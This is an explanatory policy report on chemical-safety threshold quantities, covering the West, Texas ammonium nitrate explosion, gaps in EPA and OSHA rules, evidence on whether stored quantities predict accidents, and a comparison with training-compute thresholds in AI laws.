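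| Rule | Quantity that triggers it | Held at West | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's RMP, ammonia | More than 10,000 lb | 34,000 lb | Covered, in Program 2 |
| OSHA's PSM standard, ammonia | 10,000 lb | 34,000 lb | Exempt as a retailer |
| RMP and PSM, ammonium nitrate | None | 80,000 to 120,000 lb in the building | Not covered |
| OSHA's 1971 storage rule, ammonium nitrate | More than 1,000 lb | Same | Covered, but rarely enforced |
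| Inventory report to local planners, ammonium nitrate | 10,000 lb | Same | Company reported it in 2012 |
| Homeland Security's antiterrorism rule, ammonium nitrate | 2,000 lb | Same | Company did not file |

The stock of ammonium nitrate was 8 to 120 times the quantities in the last three rules, yet none of them required the company to study how the fertilizer could explode. The inventory report went to officials and the fire department, but the law required local emergency plans only for sites with a substance on EPA's separate list of extremely hazardous substances, which includes ammonia but not ammonium nitrate. The fire department had never held a drill at the site.

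The missing antiterrorism filing shows a weakness of any threshold that relies on operators' own reports. The Department of Homeland Security did not know that the company had ammonium nitrate until the explosion.

### Why neither agency listed ammonium nitrate

EPA lists poisons that evaporate readily and substances that catch fire easily. Ammonium nitrate is a solid that farmers buy as small pellets. It gives off no toxic cloud in normal storage and does not burn by itself, but it is an oxidizer, so it supplies oxygen to burning materials.

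The class of explosives that EPA listed from 1994 to 1998 came closer to covering the fertilizer at West. It included ammonium nitrate with more than 0.2% combustible material, but according to the Chemical Safety Board, nobody makes or uses that form commercially. The fire at West probably made something similar. Heat from the burning building warmed the surface of the pile, while soot, molten asphalt from the roof and molten plastic from a conveyor mixed with the fertilizer and made it able to detonate. More air then reached the fire, and the hotter flames heated the mixture further.

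The Board could not determine where the detonation began. It may have started on the contaminated top of the pile, in hot fertilizer against an outside wall, or in an elevator pit, where confinement lets pressure build up. Like the dioxin at Seveso, the dangerous mixture formed only during the accident.

EPA considered including oxidizers such as pure ammonium nitrate when it drew up its list. It put off the decision because it lacked a sound technical method for estimating how far the effects of unstable and reactive substances would reach.

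OSHA's omission of ammonium nitrate is harder to explain, because its list includes chemicals with a reactivity rating of 3 or 4, and ammonium nitrate was rated 3. The Board concluded that OSHA had left it out inadvertently. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but decided against it, citing "resource constraints and other priorities". In 2002 the Board published a study of 167 accidents involving reactive chemicals and urged both agencies to cover such hazards. More than ten years later, EPA had not begun to write a rule.

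A threshold quantity is also hard to choose because the explosion hazard of ammonium nitrate depends on contamination and fire. At West, about 27 tonnes detonated, while 91 tonnes in a railcar did not.

OSHA's method for reactive chemicals gives a threshold for ammonium nitrate if one assumes that the whole stock detonates. Engineers often treat ammonium nitrate as about a third as powerful as TNT. On these assumptions, about 7,700 lb would produce the blast OSHA uses as its criterion, 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 meters. The building at West held 10 to 16 times as much. Seveso III's lower-tier quantity for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertilizer, by contrast, is 1,250 tonnes, more than eight times all the ammonium nitrate at West, including the railcar's.

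### The storage rule of 1971

OSHA had regulated the storage of ammonium nitrate for more than 40 years under part of its "Explosives and Blasting Agents" standard. The rule requires adequate ventilation and clean bins. The fertilizer must be in a separate building from combustible and other contaminating materials, or separated from them by a wall that resists fire for an hour. The rule allows wooden bins if the operator protects the wood from soaking up ammonium nitrate. It requires sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate.

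Few fertilizer dealers seem to have known about OSHA's storage rule for ammonium nitrate. In 1997 the Fertilizer Institute told EPA that the rule did not apply to a site with ammonium nitrate unless the site also handled explosives, an interpretation the Chemical Safety Board calls incorrect. Before the explosion, only 19 OSHA inspections had led to citations under the rule, and the Board found none between 1999 and 2013. OSHA had last inspected the West site in 1985. In October 2013 it cited the company for 24 violations, including nine serious violations of the storage rule, such as poor ventilation and untreated wooden bins.

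The Board found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with the rule. But OSHA so rarely checked for compliance that there is little evidence on whether the rule was good enough and needed only enforcement. The Board also thought the explosion might have happened even if the company had coated its wooden bins, because a coating keeps ammonium nitrate out of the wood but does not stop the wood from burning.

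In December 2014 OSHA sent its inspectors guidance on applying the rule to fertilizer dealers. The guidance clarified the rule but could not add requirements, such as sprinklers for loose fertilizer.

### The executive order and the Board's recommendations

President Obama signed Executive Order 13650 on 1 August 2013. It set up a working group, led by the Department of Homeland Security, EPA and the Department of Labor, to update policies and rules on chemical safety. Later that month the group published advice on storing ammonium nitrate.

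In December 2013, OSHA published a request for information, *Process Safety Management and Prevention of Major Chemical Accidents*, asking for comments on revising both its process safety management standard and its explosives standard. EPA published its own request for information in July 2014.

The Board completed its report in January 2016 and made 19 recommendations, ten of them about training firefighters. It recommended that EPA add fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to its list "at an appropriate threshold quantity", but did not propose a number. It asked OSHA either to list the substance under the PSM standard or to rewrite the storage rule to ban combustible materials in new buildings and require sprinklers, fire detectors and the replacement of existing wooden bins over several years.

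### EPA's rule since 2017

EPA published its amendments on 13 January 2017. They resulted from the executive order that followed the explosion at West, but they did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated substances. They changed the duties of sites already in the program, including those on accident prevention, coordination with local responders and information sharing. Three groups petitioned EPA to reconsider, and in December 2019 the first Trump administration repealed several of the main provisions.

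EPA told the Chemical Safety Board that it planned no immediate action on ammonium nitrate. The Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019) records that in March 2019 the Board closed its recommendation as "unacceptable" and decided to draft a formal petition, which would require EPA to decide within 18 months.

The recommendation reopened under President Biden. EPA proposed further amendments in August 2022, and in February 2023 it told the Chemical Safety Board that it would evaluate listing ammonium nitrate "in a future action". The Board therefore changed the recommendation's status to open with an acceptable response (*Status Change Summary*, 2023). EPA's final rule of March 2024 restored and extended many of the duties repealed in 2019 but left ammonium nitrate off the list. In December 2024 EPA refused a request to reconsider and suspend the rule.

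Three months later, the second Trump administration decided to reconsider it anyway. This was one of 31 actions that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced on 12 March 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) calls the resulting proposal of 24 February 2026 a "near-complete reversal" of the 2024 rule. The proposal does not address releases of substances outside EPA's list, so ammonium nitrate would remain off the list. EPA extended the comment period in April, and Spencer Fane reported in August that it had closed and that the final rule was still pending.

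The dispute since 2017 has therefore been over how much to require of roughly the same sites. A company like West Fertilizer would have gained or lost duties for its ammonia tanks several times, while its ammonium nitrate stayed outside the program.

### OSHA's stalled revision

OSHA's revision of the PSM standard stalled when President Trump first took office and later resumed, according to Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived*. It has since returned to the agency's list of long-term actions, and ISHN's trade press article *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action* calls it a "distant" prospect. OSHA also asked about the explosives standard in its 2013 notice on the PSM revision, so the delay affects both options the Board gave it.

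An OSHA listing of ammonium nitrate might change little at farm dealers, because the PSM standard exempts retailers. The Board had counted on OSHA's 2015 memorandum on retailers to bring these dealers under the standard, but a court set the memorandum aside eight months after the Board reported. EPA's list matters more for these sites because EPA has no such exemption for fertilizer.

### The case for listing

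Congress told EPA to consider how severe a substance's effects are, how likely releases are and how many people they could reach. The Chemical Safety Board argued that ammonium nitrate qualifies on all three grounds. Explosions of it killed more than 500 people at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and more than 500 at Texas City in 1947. Dealers store it in large amounts at many sites, often near homes. Of the 40 sites with fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate in Texas in October 2015, 83% were within a quarter of a mile of a residence and 48% were within half a mile of a school, nursing home or hospital.

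The company in West handled both a listed substance, ammonia, and an unlisted one, ammonium nitrate, which allows a rough comparison. Employees and responders knew more about the dangers of the ammonia, for which the company had a hazard review, an emergency plan and training. The owners had also corrected problems when regulators cited them. But the company repeatedly failed to act on an insurer's safety recommendations, including one to replace corroded wiring, and the insurer dropped it in 2010.

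Listing would also have required a worst-case calculation. Under EPA's blast formula, 60 US tons would break windows about 450 meters (1,470 feet) away, again assuming ammonium nitrate is a third as powerful as TNT. The apartments, nursing home, intermediate school and high school were within that distance. The middle school was farther away and still suffered serious damage, so the estimate may be too low.

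This information would have mattered most to the firefighters, who made up most of the dead. The Board concluded that an immediate evacuation would probably have reduced deaths and injuries. A plan telling responders to withdraw from an ammonium nitrate fire could have saved lives even if the explosion still happened.

### The case against

One objection to listing ammonium nitrate rests on the Clean Air Act, which defines an accidental release as an unanticipated "emission" into the air. In October 2014 the Agricultural Retailers Association argued to EPA that this covers gases and liquids but not solids. The Board answered that a blast wave is an emission too, and pointed out that EPA had based its old threshold for explosives on the reach of the blast. But EPA withdrew the explosives listing as part of a settlement, so the precedent is weak support if a new listing is challenged in court.

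Opponents can also argue that existing powers are enough, because OSHA could enforce its storage rule and EPA told the Board in 2014 that the general duty clause already covers reactive substances. But EPA did not use the clause against the company even after the explosion, and the Board doubted that a broad duty could replace a specific rule for small dealers.

The benefit of a listing is also uncertain. In its 2011 plan for its ammonia, the company named toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards but not fire or explosion, although the tanks stood beside a wooden building full of ammonium nitrate. A similar plan for the ammonium nitrate might have been just as incomplete. Better storage buildings would reduce the hazard more directly, and OSHA could require them without using the PSM list.

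Much of the cost would fall on farm suppliers. In March 2014, 1,351 American sites reported holding ammonium nitrate above Homeland Security's threshold quantities, and 46% of them stocked it for agricultural uses such as sales to farmers. Adding all the sites would enlarge EPA's program by up to 12%, though some are already in it for ammonia. The top of EPA's 1996 range for Program 2 documentation was 180 hours a year. If each site spent that long, the total would be about 243,000 hours a year, or $12 million at $50 an hour.

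Insured losses at West equal about 19 years of those paperwork costs, not counting the deaths. Listing ammonium nitrate would therefore justify its paperwork costs if it prevented one such accident in two decades, but nobody has shown that it would. Sprinklers and new bins would cost extra, and some small dealers might stop selling ammonium nitrate rather than pay for them.

Listing ammonium nitrate also would not change how far existing stores are from homes. Western Australia's code of practice calls for at least 240 meters between homes and a store of more than 10 tonnes, and a site closer than that may have to hold less. The apartment complex in West was 137 meters from the store.

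## Whether threshold quantities track the severity of accidents

A threshold quantity is a good way to choose which sites to regulate if sites with larger stocks have more or worse accidents, if a threshold amount of one substance is about as dangerous as a threshold amount of another, and if few serious accidents happen at sites outside the rules. The evidence is best on how often accidents happen and poor on catastrophes, which are so rare that a single accident can dominate years of records.

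### Larger stocks and the number of accidents

Most of the evidence comes from EPA's program. Each risk management plan must list the past five years' accidents in covered processes that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm off site. Kleindorfer and colleagues analyzed the first round of filings in a 2003 publication and added the second round in a 2007 report.

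| | Filed 1999–2000 | Filed 2004–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 15,145 | 12,065 |
| Accidents in the previous five years | 1,896 | 1,214 |
| Sites with at least one accident | 1,173 (7.7%) | 774 (6.4%) |
| Sites with two or more | 338 (2.2%) | 196 (1.6%) |
| Workers killed / injured | 32 / 1,923 | 44 / 1,347 |
| Other people killed / injured | 0 / 153 | 4 / 140 |

The few sites with repeated accidents had more than half of all accidents in each round. About 23% of the accidents in each round had no reported consequences, so sites differed in what they chose to list.

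To find out whether hazard predicts accidents, Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, gave each site in the first round a "total hazard" score based on EPA's thresholds:

Total hazard = log2(q1/T1) + log2(q2/T2) + …

Here q is the largest amount of a substance on the site and T is its threshold quantity. The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the threshold must double to reach q. A site with 20,000 lb of chlorine holds eight times the threshold of 2,500 lb, which is three doublings. If it also has 40,000 lb of ammonia, four times the threshold, that adds two doublings, for a score of 5.

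The chance of an accident rose steeply with the score, according to the 2007 report.

| Total hazard score | Sites with any accident in five years | Sites with any injured worker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under 4% | About 3–4% |
| 50 to 150 | About 40% | About 30% |
| 300 to 400 | Nearly 100% | 50–60% |

The score rises with the number of listed substances as well as their quantities. A single stock a million times its threshold would add only 20 points, so any site that scores above 50 must handle several listed substances. Such a site also has more tanks, pumps and valves that can leak. A site with ten substances at twice their thresholds scores 10, the same as a site with one substance at 1,024 times its threshold. The results therefore support the idea that sites far above the thresholds have more accidents, but they do not separate the effect of a large stock from the effect of a complicated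 plant.

The chance of an accident also rose with the number of employees, another sign of a large or complicated plant. It was below 3% at sites with fewer than 10 workers and near 30% at sites with 1,000, and it leveled off above that.

Sites that filed in both rounds held larger stocks the second time, but their accident rate fell. Almost all of the drop was in accidents that injured workers on site. Accidents with effects off site did not become rarer. Sites may have become safer for their workers, or they may have stopped reporting minor injuries. Kleindorfer and colleagues think a change in reporting explains at least part of the drop.

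### Upper-tier and lower-tier sites in Europe

The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) counted 421 major accidents in Europe from 2000 to 2014, about 70% of them in upper-tier establishments. If the upper tier made up 43% of establishments in those years, as it did in 2022, an upper-tier site was about three times as likely as a lower-tier one to have a major accident.

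Part of this difference comes from the definition of a major accident. An accident can qualify, even if nobody is hurt, by involving at least 5% of a substance's upper-tier quantity, which is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine. Sites with larger stocks can more easily lose that much. The European Commission lists the quantity involved first among the most common reasons for reporting accidents from 2019 to 2022, ahead of damage to property.

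The gap also varies by industry. In *Lower tier sites*, Wood (2023) reports that lower-tier sites had 74% of the major accidents since 2000 in power supply, 42% in waste treatment and 10% in general chemicals. Wood's selection of reports from 2022 and 2023 includes seven fatal accidents, all at upper-tier sites, and five releases of biogas, four of them at lower-tier sites. This is consistent with upper-tier plants being more deadly, but seven accidents is a small sample, and a refinery or explosives factory differs from a biogas plant in much more than the quantity of dangerous substances it holds.

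The European records are also incomplete. eMARS, the Commission's accident database, carries a warning that its figures are unreliable for the latest three years, because reports take about that long to complete. The text of the Commission's 2025 report gives 40 deaths in reported accidents from 2019 to 2022, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

### Larger stocks and worse accidents

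Most of the American results concern whether a site had any accident and give little information about severity. In the figures above, about three-quarters of the sites with an accident also had an injured worker at scores of 50 to 150, compared with only half to 60% at scores of 300 to 400. Because this share does not rise with the score, a larger total hazard seems to mean more accidents but not a more harmful typical accident. However, this measure does not distinguish a minor injury, such as one burned hand, from a disaster.

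Kleindorfer and colleagues drew no statistical conclusions about deaths or hospital stays because the disasters are too few to analyze. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery caused 15 of the 44 worker deaths in the second round. In the first round, 4,624 of the 6,057 people who received medical treatment without being hospitalized had been exposed to a single leak, from a railroad tank car at a chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana.

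British researchers had met the same problem by 1980. Wilson collected accidents in which a liquefied toxic gas had killed at least four people, and could not relate the number of casualties to the amount of gas released or even to the speed of the release. Four of the chlorine accidents, in each of which a tank burst, show why:

| Place and year | Chlorine lost (tonnes) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| St. Auban, France, 1926 | 25 | 19 |
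| Zarnesti, Romania, 1939 | 21 to 25 | 68 |
| Rauma, Finland, 1947 | 30 | 19 |
| Wilsum, Germany, 1952 | 15 | 7 |

Wilson put the differences down partly to luck, since the wind sometimes carried the gas over empty land, and partly to how well people evacuated. The largest release in the table is only twice the size of the smallest, so any effect of quantity would be hard to see. Wilson's list also leaves out every release that killed fewer than four people, including the many small ones that would have shown whether small releases are safer.

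Quantity and severity were just as mismatched in the two French accidents of 2025 that counted as major under the Seveso Directive. BARPI's *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026), the yearly inventory of the French environment ministry's accident office, describes a fire at a site with 950 tonnes of hazardous waste, which kept 1,900 people indoors for more than ten hours. In the other, a reactor exploded while workers were treating 900 kg of silicone oil, killing two of them.

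The amount of a substance held at a site limits how severe an accident can be, but does not by itself predict how severe it will be. A site holding one tonne of chlorine can release at most one tonne. Within that limit, the harm depends on the wind, the warning time and the number of people nearby.

A site's record of ordinary workplace injuries also has weaknesses as a predictor of major accidents. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, matched 1,086 sites in EPA's program with the injury records that OSHA collects, and found only weak evidence that sites with fewer everyday injuries had fewer major accidents. BP had improved its injury rates before the Texas City explosion and wrongly took this as a sign that its processes were safe.

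Among 2,023 sites whose parent companies published accounts, each doubling of the parent's debt-to-equity ratio was also associated with a 12% higher risk of injury, after adjusting for the site's size and total hazard. Company debt would be an impractical criterion for deciding which tanks to regulate, but the result shows that two sites with the same stock can have quite different risks.

### Equal thresholds and equal danger

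The total hazard score assumes that twice the threshold of chlorine is as dangerous as twice the threshold of any other substance. EPA's method gives little assurance of this, since the agency ranked its toxic substances and then assigned round-number thresholds to the ranks. In *Threshold Quantity Criteria for Risk Management Programs*, Batterman and Kovacs (2003) calculated how far a harmful concentration would spread if a threshold amount of each of the 77 toxic substances escaped. The hazard zones were up to 40 km long. Estimates at such distances are very rough, but the zone for a threshold amount of chlorine would be only about 5 km long in the plume model under EPA's worst-case weather.

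The spread is visible even in ordinary weather. The next table gives the distance at which a threshold amount of each of six substances, released over one hour, would thin out to the IDLH, the concentration from which a healthy worker could just escape. The distances are calculated with OSHA's plume model and the IDLH values in force when EPA was drawing up its list.

| Substance | EPA threshold (lb) | IDLH (ppm) | Distance to the IDLH (meters) |
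|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene (gas) | 500 | 2 | 165 |
| Chlorine (gas) | 2,500 | 30 | 110 |
| Ammonia (gas) | 10,000 | 500 | 110 |
| Acrolein (liquid) | 5,000 | 5 | 460 |
| Methyl isocyanate (liquid) | 10,000 | 20 | 315 |
| Acrylonitrile (liquid) | 20,000 | 500 | 90 |

The thresholds track severity fairly well for the three gases, with danger distances between 110 and 165 meters. For the liquids, the distances range from 90 meters for acrylonitrile to 460 meters for acrolein. Because the area in danger grows with the square of the distance, a threshold amount of acrolein would endanger about 26 times as much ground as one of acrylonitrile. The model overstates the danger of a cool spill, but acrolein and methyl isocyanate both boil below 55 °C, so a fire or a runaway reaction could evaporate a whole stock within the hour.

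EPA's single threshold for flammable substances is not much of a problem, because the distance a blast reaches increases slowly with its energy. Hydrogen releases about two and a half times as much heat per pound as propane, but a threshold amount of hydrogen would break windows out to about 385 meters, compared with 280 meters for propane.

Threshold amounts of a flammable gas and a toxic gas are much harder to equate, because a toxic cloud can travel much farther than a blast and does a different kind of damage. In the accident records, stocks of toxic substances were associated mainly with worker injuries, and stocks of flammable substances with property damage. A score that adds toxic and flammable stocks together has no natural unit of harm.

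*EPA RFI*, a note by the safety consultancy Primatech, reports that in 2014 EPA asked for comments on recalculating its thresholds from Acute Exposure Guideline Levels, which are newer exposure limits for the public. Recalculation could have narrowed the differences between substances, but EPA has not changed the thresholds.

### Accidents outside the rules

The Chemical Safety Board made the best-known attempt to count American accidents that fall outside the thresholds. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) identified 167 serious accidents between 1980 and 2001 in which chemicals had reacted out of control, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. The report found that more than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor EPA's rule covered. About 30% happened at sites that used chemicals in bulk instead of making them, and nearly a third affected the public,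 ISHN reported.

The deaths come to about five a year, compared with six to nine worker deaths a year in processes covered by EPA's program, according to the following decade's filings. If the deaths were split between covered and uncovered chemicals in the same proportion as the accidents, uncovered reactive chemicals killed two or three people a year, about a third as many as all the covered processes together. The comparison is rough because some accidents belong to both groups. The Board's total is also probably too low, because no comprehensive source of information on reactive accidents existed. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* gives this as one reason the study took two years.

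Most of these accidents fell outside the rules because the chemical was not on a list, so a lower threshold would not have covered them. The same was true of the ammonium nitrate at West and of a 2020 explosion that killed a worker at Optima Belle in West Virginia. According to Primatech, the Board blamed the gap partly on fixed chemical lists.

Releases smaller than a threshold quantity also cause harm at processes the rules cover. An accident seldom releases everything that a process holds, so the release can be below the threshold even when the amount held is above it. In its letter on EPA's 2026 proposal, the Chemical Safety Board (2026) describes three accidents at a Honeywell plant in Geismar, Louisiana. A release of hydrogen fluoride killed an employee in 2021. In January 2023, an explosion released just over 800 lb of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 lb of chlorine, below EPA's thresholds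 of 1,000 and 2,500 lb. Another release of hydrogen fluoride seriously injured a contractor in 2024.

In Europe, official figures on major accidents cannot show how many accidents happen below the thresholds, because only an accident at a Seveso site can be classed as major. France's wider records give some idea. BARPI counted 74 accidents at Seveso sites in 2025 and 442 at other industrial and farm sites regulated under French environmental law, so 86% of these accidents were at sites the directive does not cover.

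Sites above the Seveso thresholds, however, had many more accidents per site than the others. The French inspectorate's *Bilan année 2024 de l'action de l'inspection des installations classées ICPE* (2025) gives 1,299 Seveso sites, about 40,000 other sites with a permit or registration, and 450,000 smaller installations that operators only have to declare. Seveso sites had about 5.7 accidents per 100 sites. The other sites had 1.1 per 100 if all their accidents happened at those with a permit or registration, and 0.1 if the accidents were spread across the smaller installations too.

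Many of the other accidents were also of a kind that a rule about chlorine tanks would not have prevented. Waste management had the most accidents and incidents of any industry, followed by farming, where most were fires. The counts also depend on reporting. Accidents at sites outside the directive rose by 24% in 2025, when the ministry was reminding operators of their duty to report ahead of a compulsory online system.

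Some sites below the thresholds could still cause a large release. A site with 9 tonnes of chlorine and no other dangerous substances is outside the Seveso directive, yet it holds more than seven times the 1.25 tonnes whose release would count as a major accident at a site the directive covers. Castro Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria*, propose dividing every plant's stock by the upper-tier quantity and treating 5% as the point where concern begins, whatever the plant's legal status. For chlorine, that point would be 1.25 tonnes, close to EPA's threshold of 1.13 tonnes.

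### The selection problem

None of these studies shows what would happen if a regulator moved a threshold. Sites above a threshold hold more of the substance than those below it and must also run a safety program, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effect of the quantity from that of the program. EPA's data do not include sites below the threshold.

A made-up example shows how this distorts the results. Suppose a site's five-year risk of an accident is 1% for each threshold amount it holds, and the safety program required at covered sites cuts that risk in half. A site with 0.9 of the threshold has a risk of 0.9%, and a site with 1.1 times the threshold has a risk of 0.55%, so the larger stock appears safer. A site with four times the threshold has a risk of 2%. Among covered sites alone, risk therefore rises by 0.5 percentage points per threshold amount, which is half the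 true effect of the stock.

Elliott and colleagues point to a similar effect among the covered sites, where those with the most dangerous processes may also spend the most on controlling them. If so, the link between total hazard and accidents in the American data understates how dangerous large stocks would be without those precautions. Other biases overstate the danger, because a high hazard score partly reflects how complicated a plant is and because large sites may report small accidents more faithfully.

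The same difficulty affects comparisons between rules. Sites under OSHA's PSM standard had far more accidents than other sites in EPA's program, and size and total hazard explained only about half of the difference. The standard covers the refineries and chemical plants, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the kind of process rather than from the standard itself.

Elliott and colleagues found that the worst-case results that sites had filed rose with total hazard. Security restrictions kept them from using those results in their statistical work, so they also could not test whether the distance an accident might reach predicts harm better than the amount held.

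A stronger test would compare accidents at sites just above and just below a threshold, which should be nearly identical apart from the safety program. It would need accident reports from both groups and a count of the sites in each. The reports can come from the Chemical Safety Board, which since 2020 has required operators to report releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial property damage, whatever quantity the site holds. The counts could come from the inventories that sites file for local emergency planning.

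## Comparison with training-compute thresholds for AI models, 2023–2026

Since 2023 some lawmakers have used training-compute thresholds to decide which AI models need special safety measures, much as chemical rules use threshold quantities to decide which sites do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which adjusts a model's internal values as it processes large amounts of data.

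According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. They put the cost of renting newer chips at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

### The legal numbers

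President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first training-compute threshold. Companies had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, 2025, *AI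 Act*, updated October 2026).

In the United States, regulation of advanced AI models has shifted to the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. So does the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models. It takes effect in 2027.

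| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

New York has opened registration for large AI developers, and its attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

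### The case for the likeness

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter available, for reasons that also apply to counting tonnes of chlorine. A developer can easily estimate compute before training, from the model's design and the amount of data. A company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model. A developer who stays under a threshold by using the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model, just as an operator who cuts a stock of chlorine gets a less hazardous site.

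Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, make much the same case. They add that the high cost of large training runs keeps small companies, universities and individual researchers out of the rules. They want the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not to settle how dangerous a model is. California law requires state officials to consider some of these advantages when they review the definitions: how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell before training that it will apply to them.

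The first Seveso Directive is also a precedent for using thresholds to limit the number of regulated companies. Williams recorded that its negotiators used the threshold quantities to avoid overstretching the authorities. California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to follow the most advanced AI models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Heim and Koessler compare training-compute thresholds with a different EPA program, which studies the ecological risk of a contaminated site in detail only if a pollutant exceeds a set concentration. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Neither example concerns stocks of dangerous substances, so the more detailed comparison with the Seveso, OSHA and EPA thresholds is based on the texts and history of the rules, not on their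 claims.

### How lawmakers chose the numbers

OSHA's method for toxic chemicals started from a harmful concentration 100 meters away and worked back to a quantity in pounds. Regulators set the AI thresholds by reference to existing models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, so the American order was aimed at future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered a few models, including Inflection-2 and, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

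This is closer to how European officials set many of the Seveso quantities, using expert judgment and estimates of how many sites each option would cover. Even whether Europe or America has the lower threshold is a matter of choice. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, but its chlorine thresholds are much higher than the American ones.

California's law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But it contains no calculation linking that harm to its threshold of 10^26 operations. EPA's worst-case formulas, by contrast, calculate how far away an explosion of a given weight of propane would break windows.

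### What the numbers measure

A threshold quantity applies to the amount of a substance held at a site, and a site that gets rid of its stock leaves the program. Training compute measures work already done, so it never goes down. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations stays above California's threshold even if almost nobody uses it.

A site has to count a second tonne of chlorine, which doubles the amount that can escape, but a second copy of a model adds nothing to the training compute even though it can do as much harm as the first. The compute threshold therefore does not measure how widely people use a model, although wide use is one of the reasons Heim and Koessler give for worrying about capable models.

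The biggest difference is that the amount of chlorine on a site limits how severe an accident can be, whereas training compute doesn't limit the harm a model can cause. Heim and Koessler say that more compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, which usually increases its abilities, which in turn usually increases risk. Because none of these relationships is exact, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

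Improvements made after the main training run further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the top of that range is above California's threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for this by setting the threshold up to about ten times lower.

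Abilities can also appear suddenly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, early versions of GPT-3, a language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Even if they are right, the jumps could still be dangerous, because a correct answer may be useful where a nearly correct one often is not.

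The quantity of a chemical on site usually limits the harm an accident can cause, with exceptions such as the dioxin at Seveso, which formed during the accident. Such surprises are unusual with chlorine or ammonia, whereas a developer can discover unexpected abilities in any new model.

### Whether the numbers age

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a tonne of chlorine stays equally dangerous over time, while the compute needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. Hooker warned in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds that they could quickly become obsolete.

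Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would have taken about 6 × 10^24 three years later:

1. Three years is 36 months, or four periods of nine months.
2. Four doublings make a factor of 16.
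3. Dividing 10^26 by 16 gives about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

By contrast, a release of 1,500 lb of chlorine, OSHA's threshold quantity, would produce the same cloud in 2026 as in 1992. Chemical thresholds can become outdated when toxicity data improve, as EPA's did for methyl isocyanate, but such changes correct a measurement and do not recur every nine months.

Lawmakers should not necessarily lower the compute thresholds at the same pace. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for lowering them more slowly or even raising them. Experience may show that models just above a threshold are harmless, and society may get better at defending itself. The compute that a dollar buys also doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies, and lowering it would add even more of them.

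The first version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model only if it met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have set the effective threshold. After 2.1 years of falling prices, the same sum would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26. The effective threshold would have risen every year while the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell. The 2026 amendment removed the cost condition.

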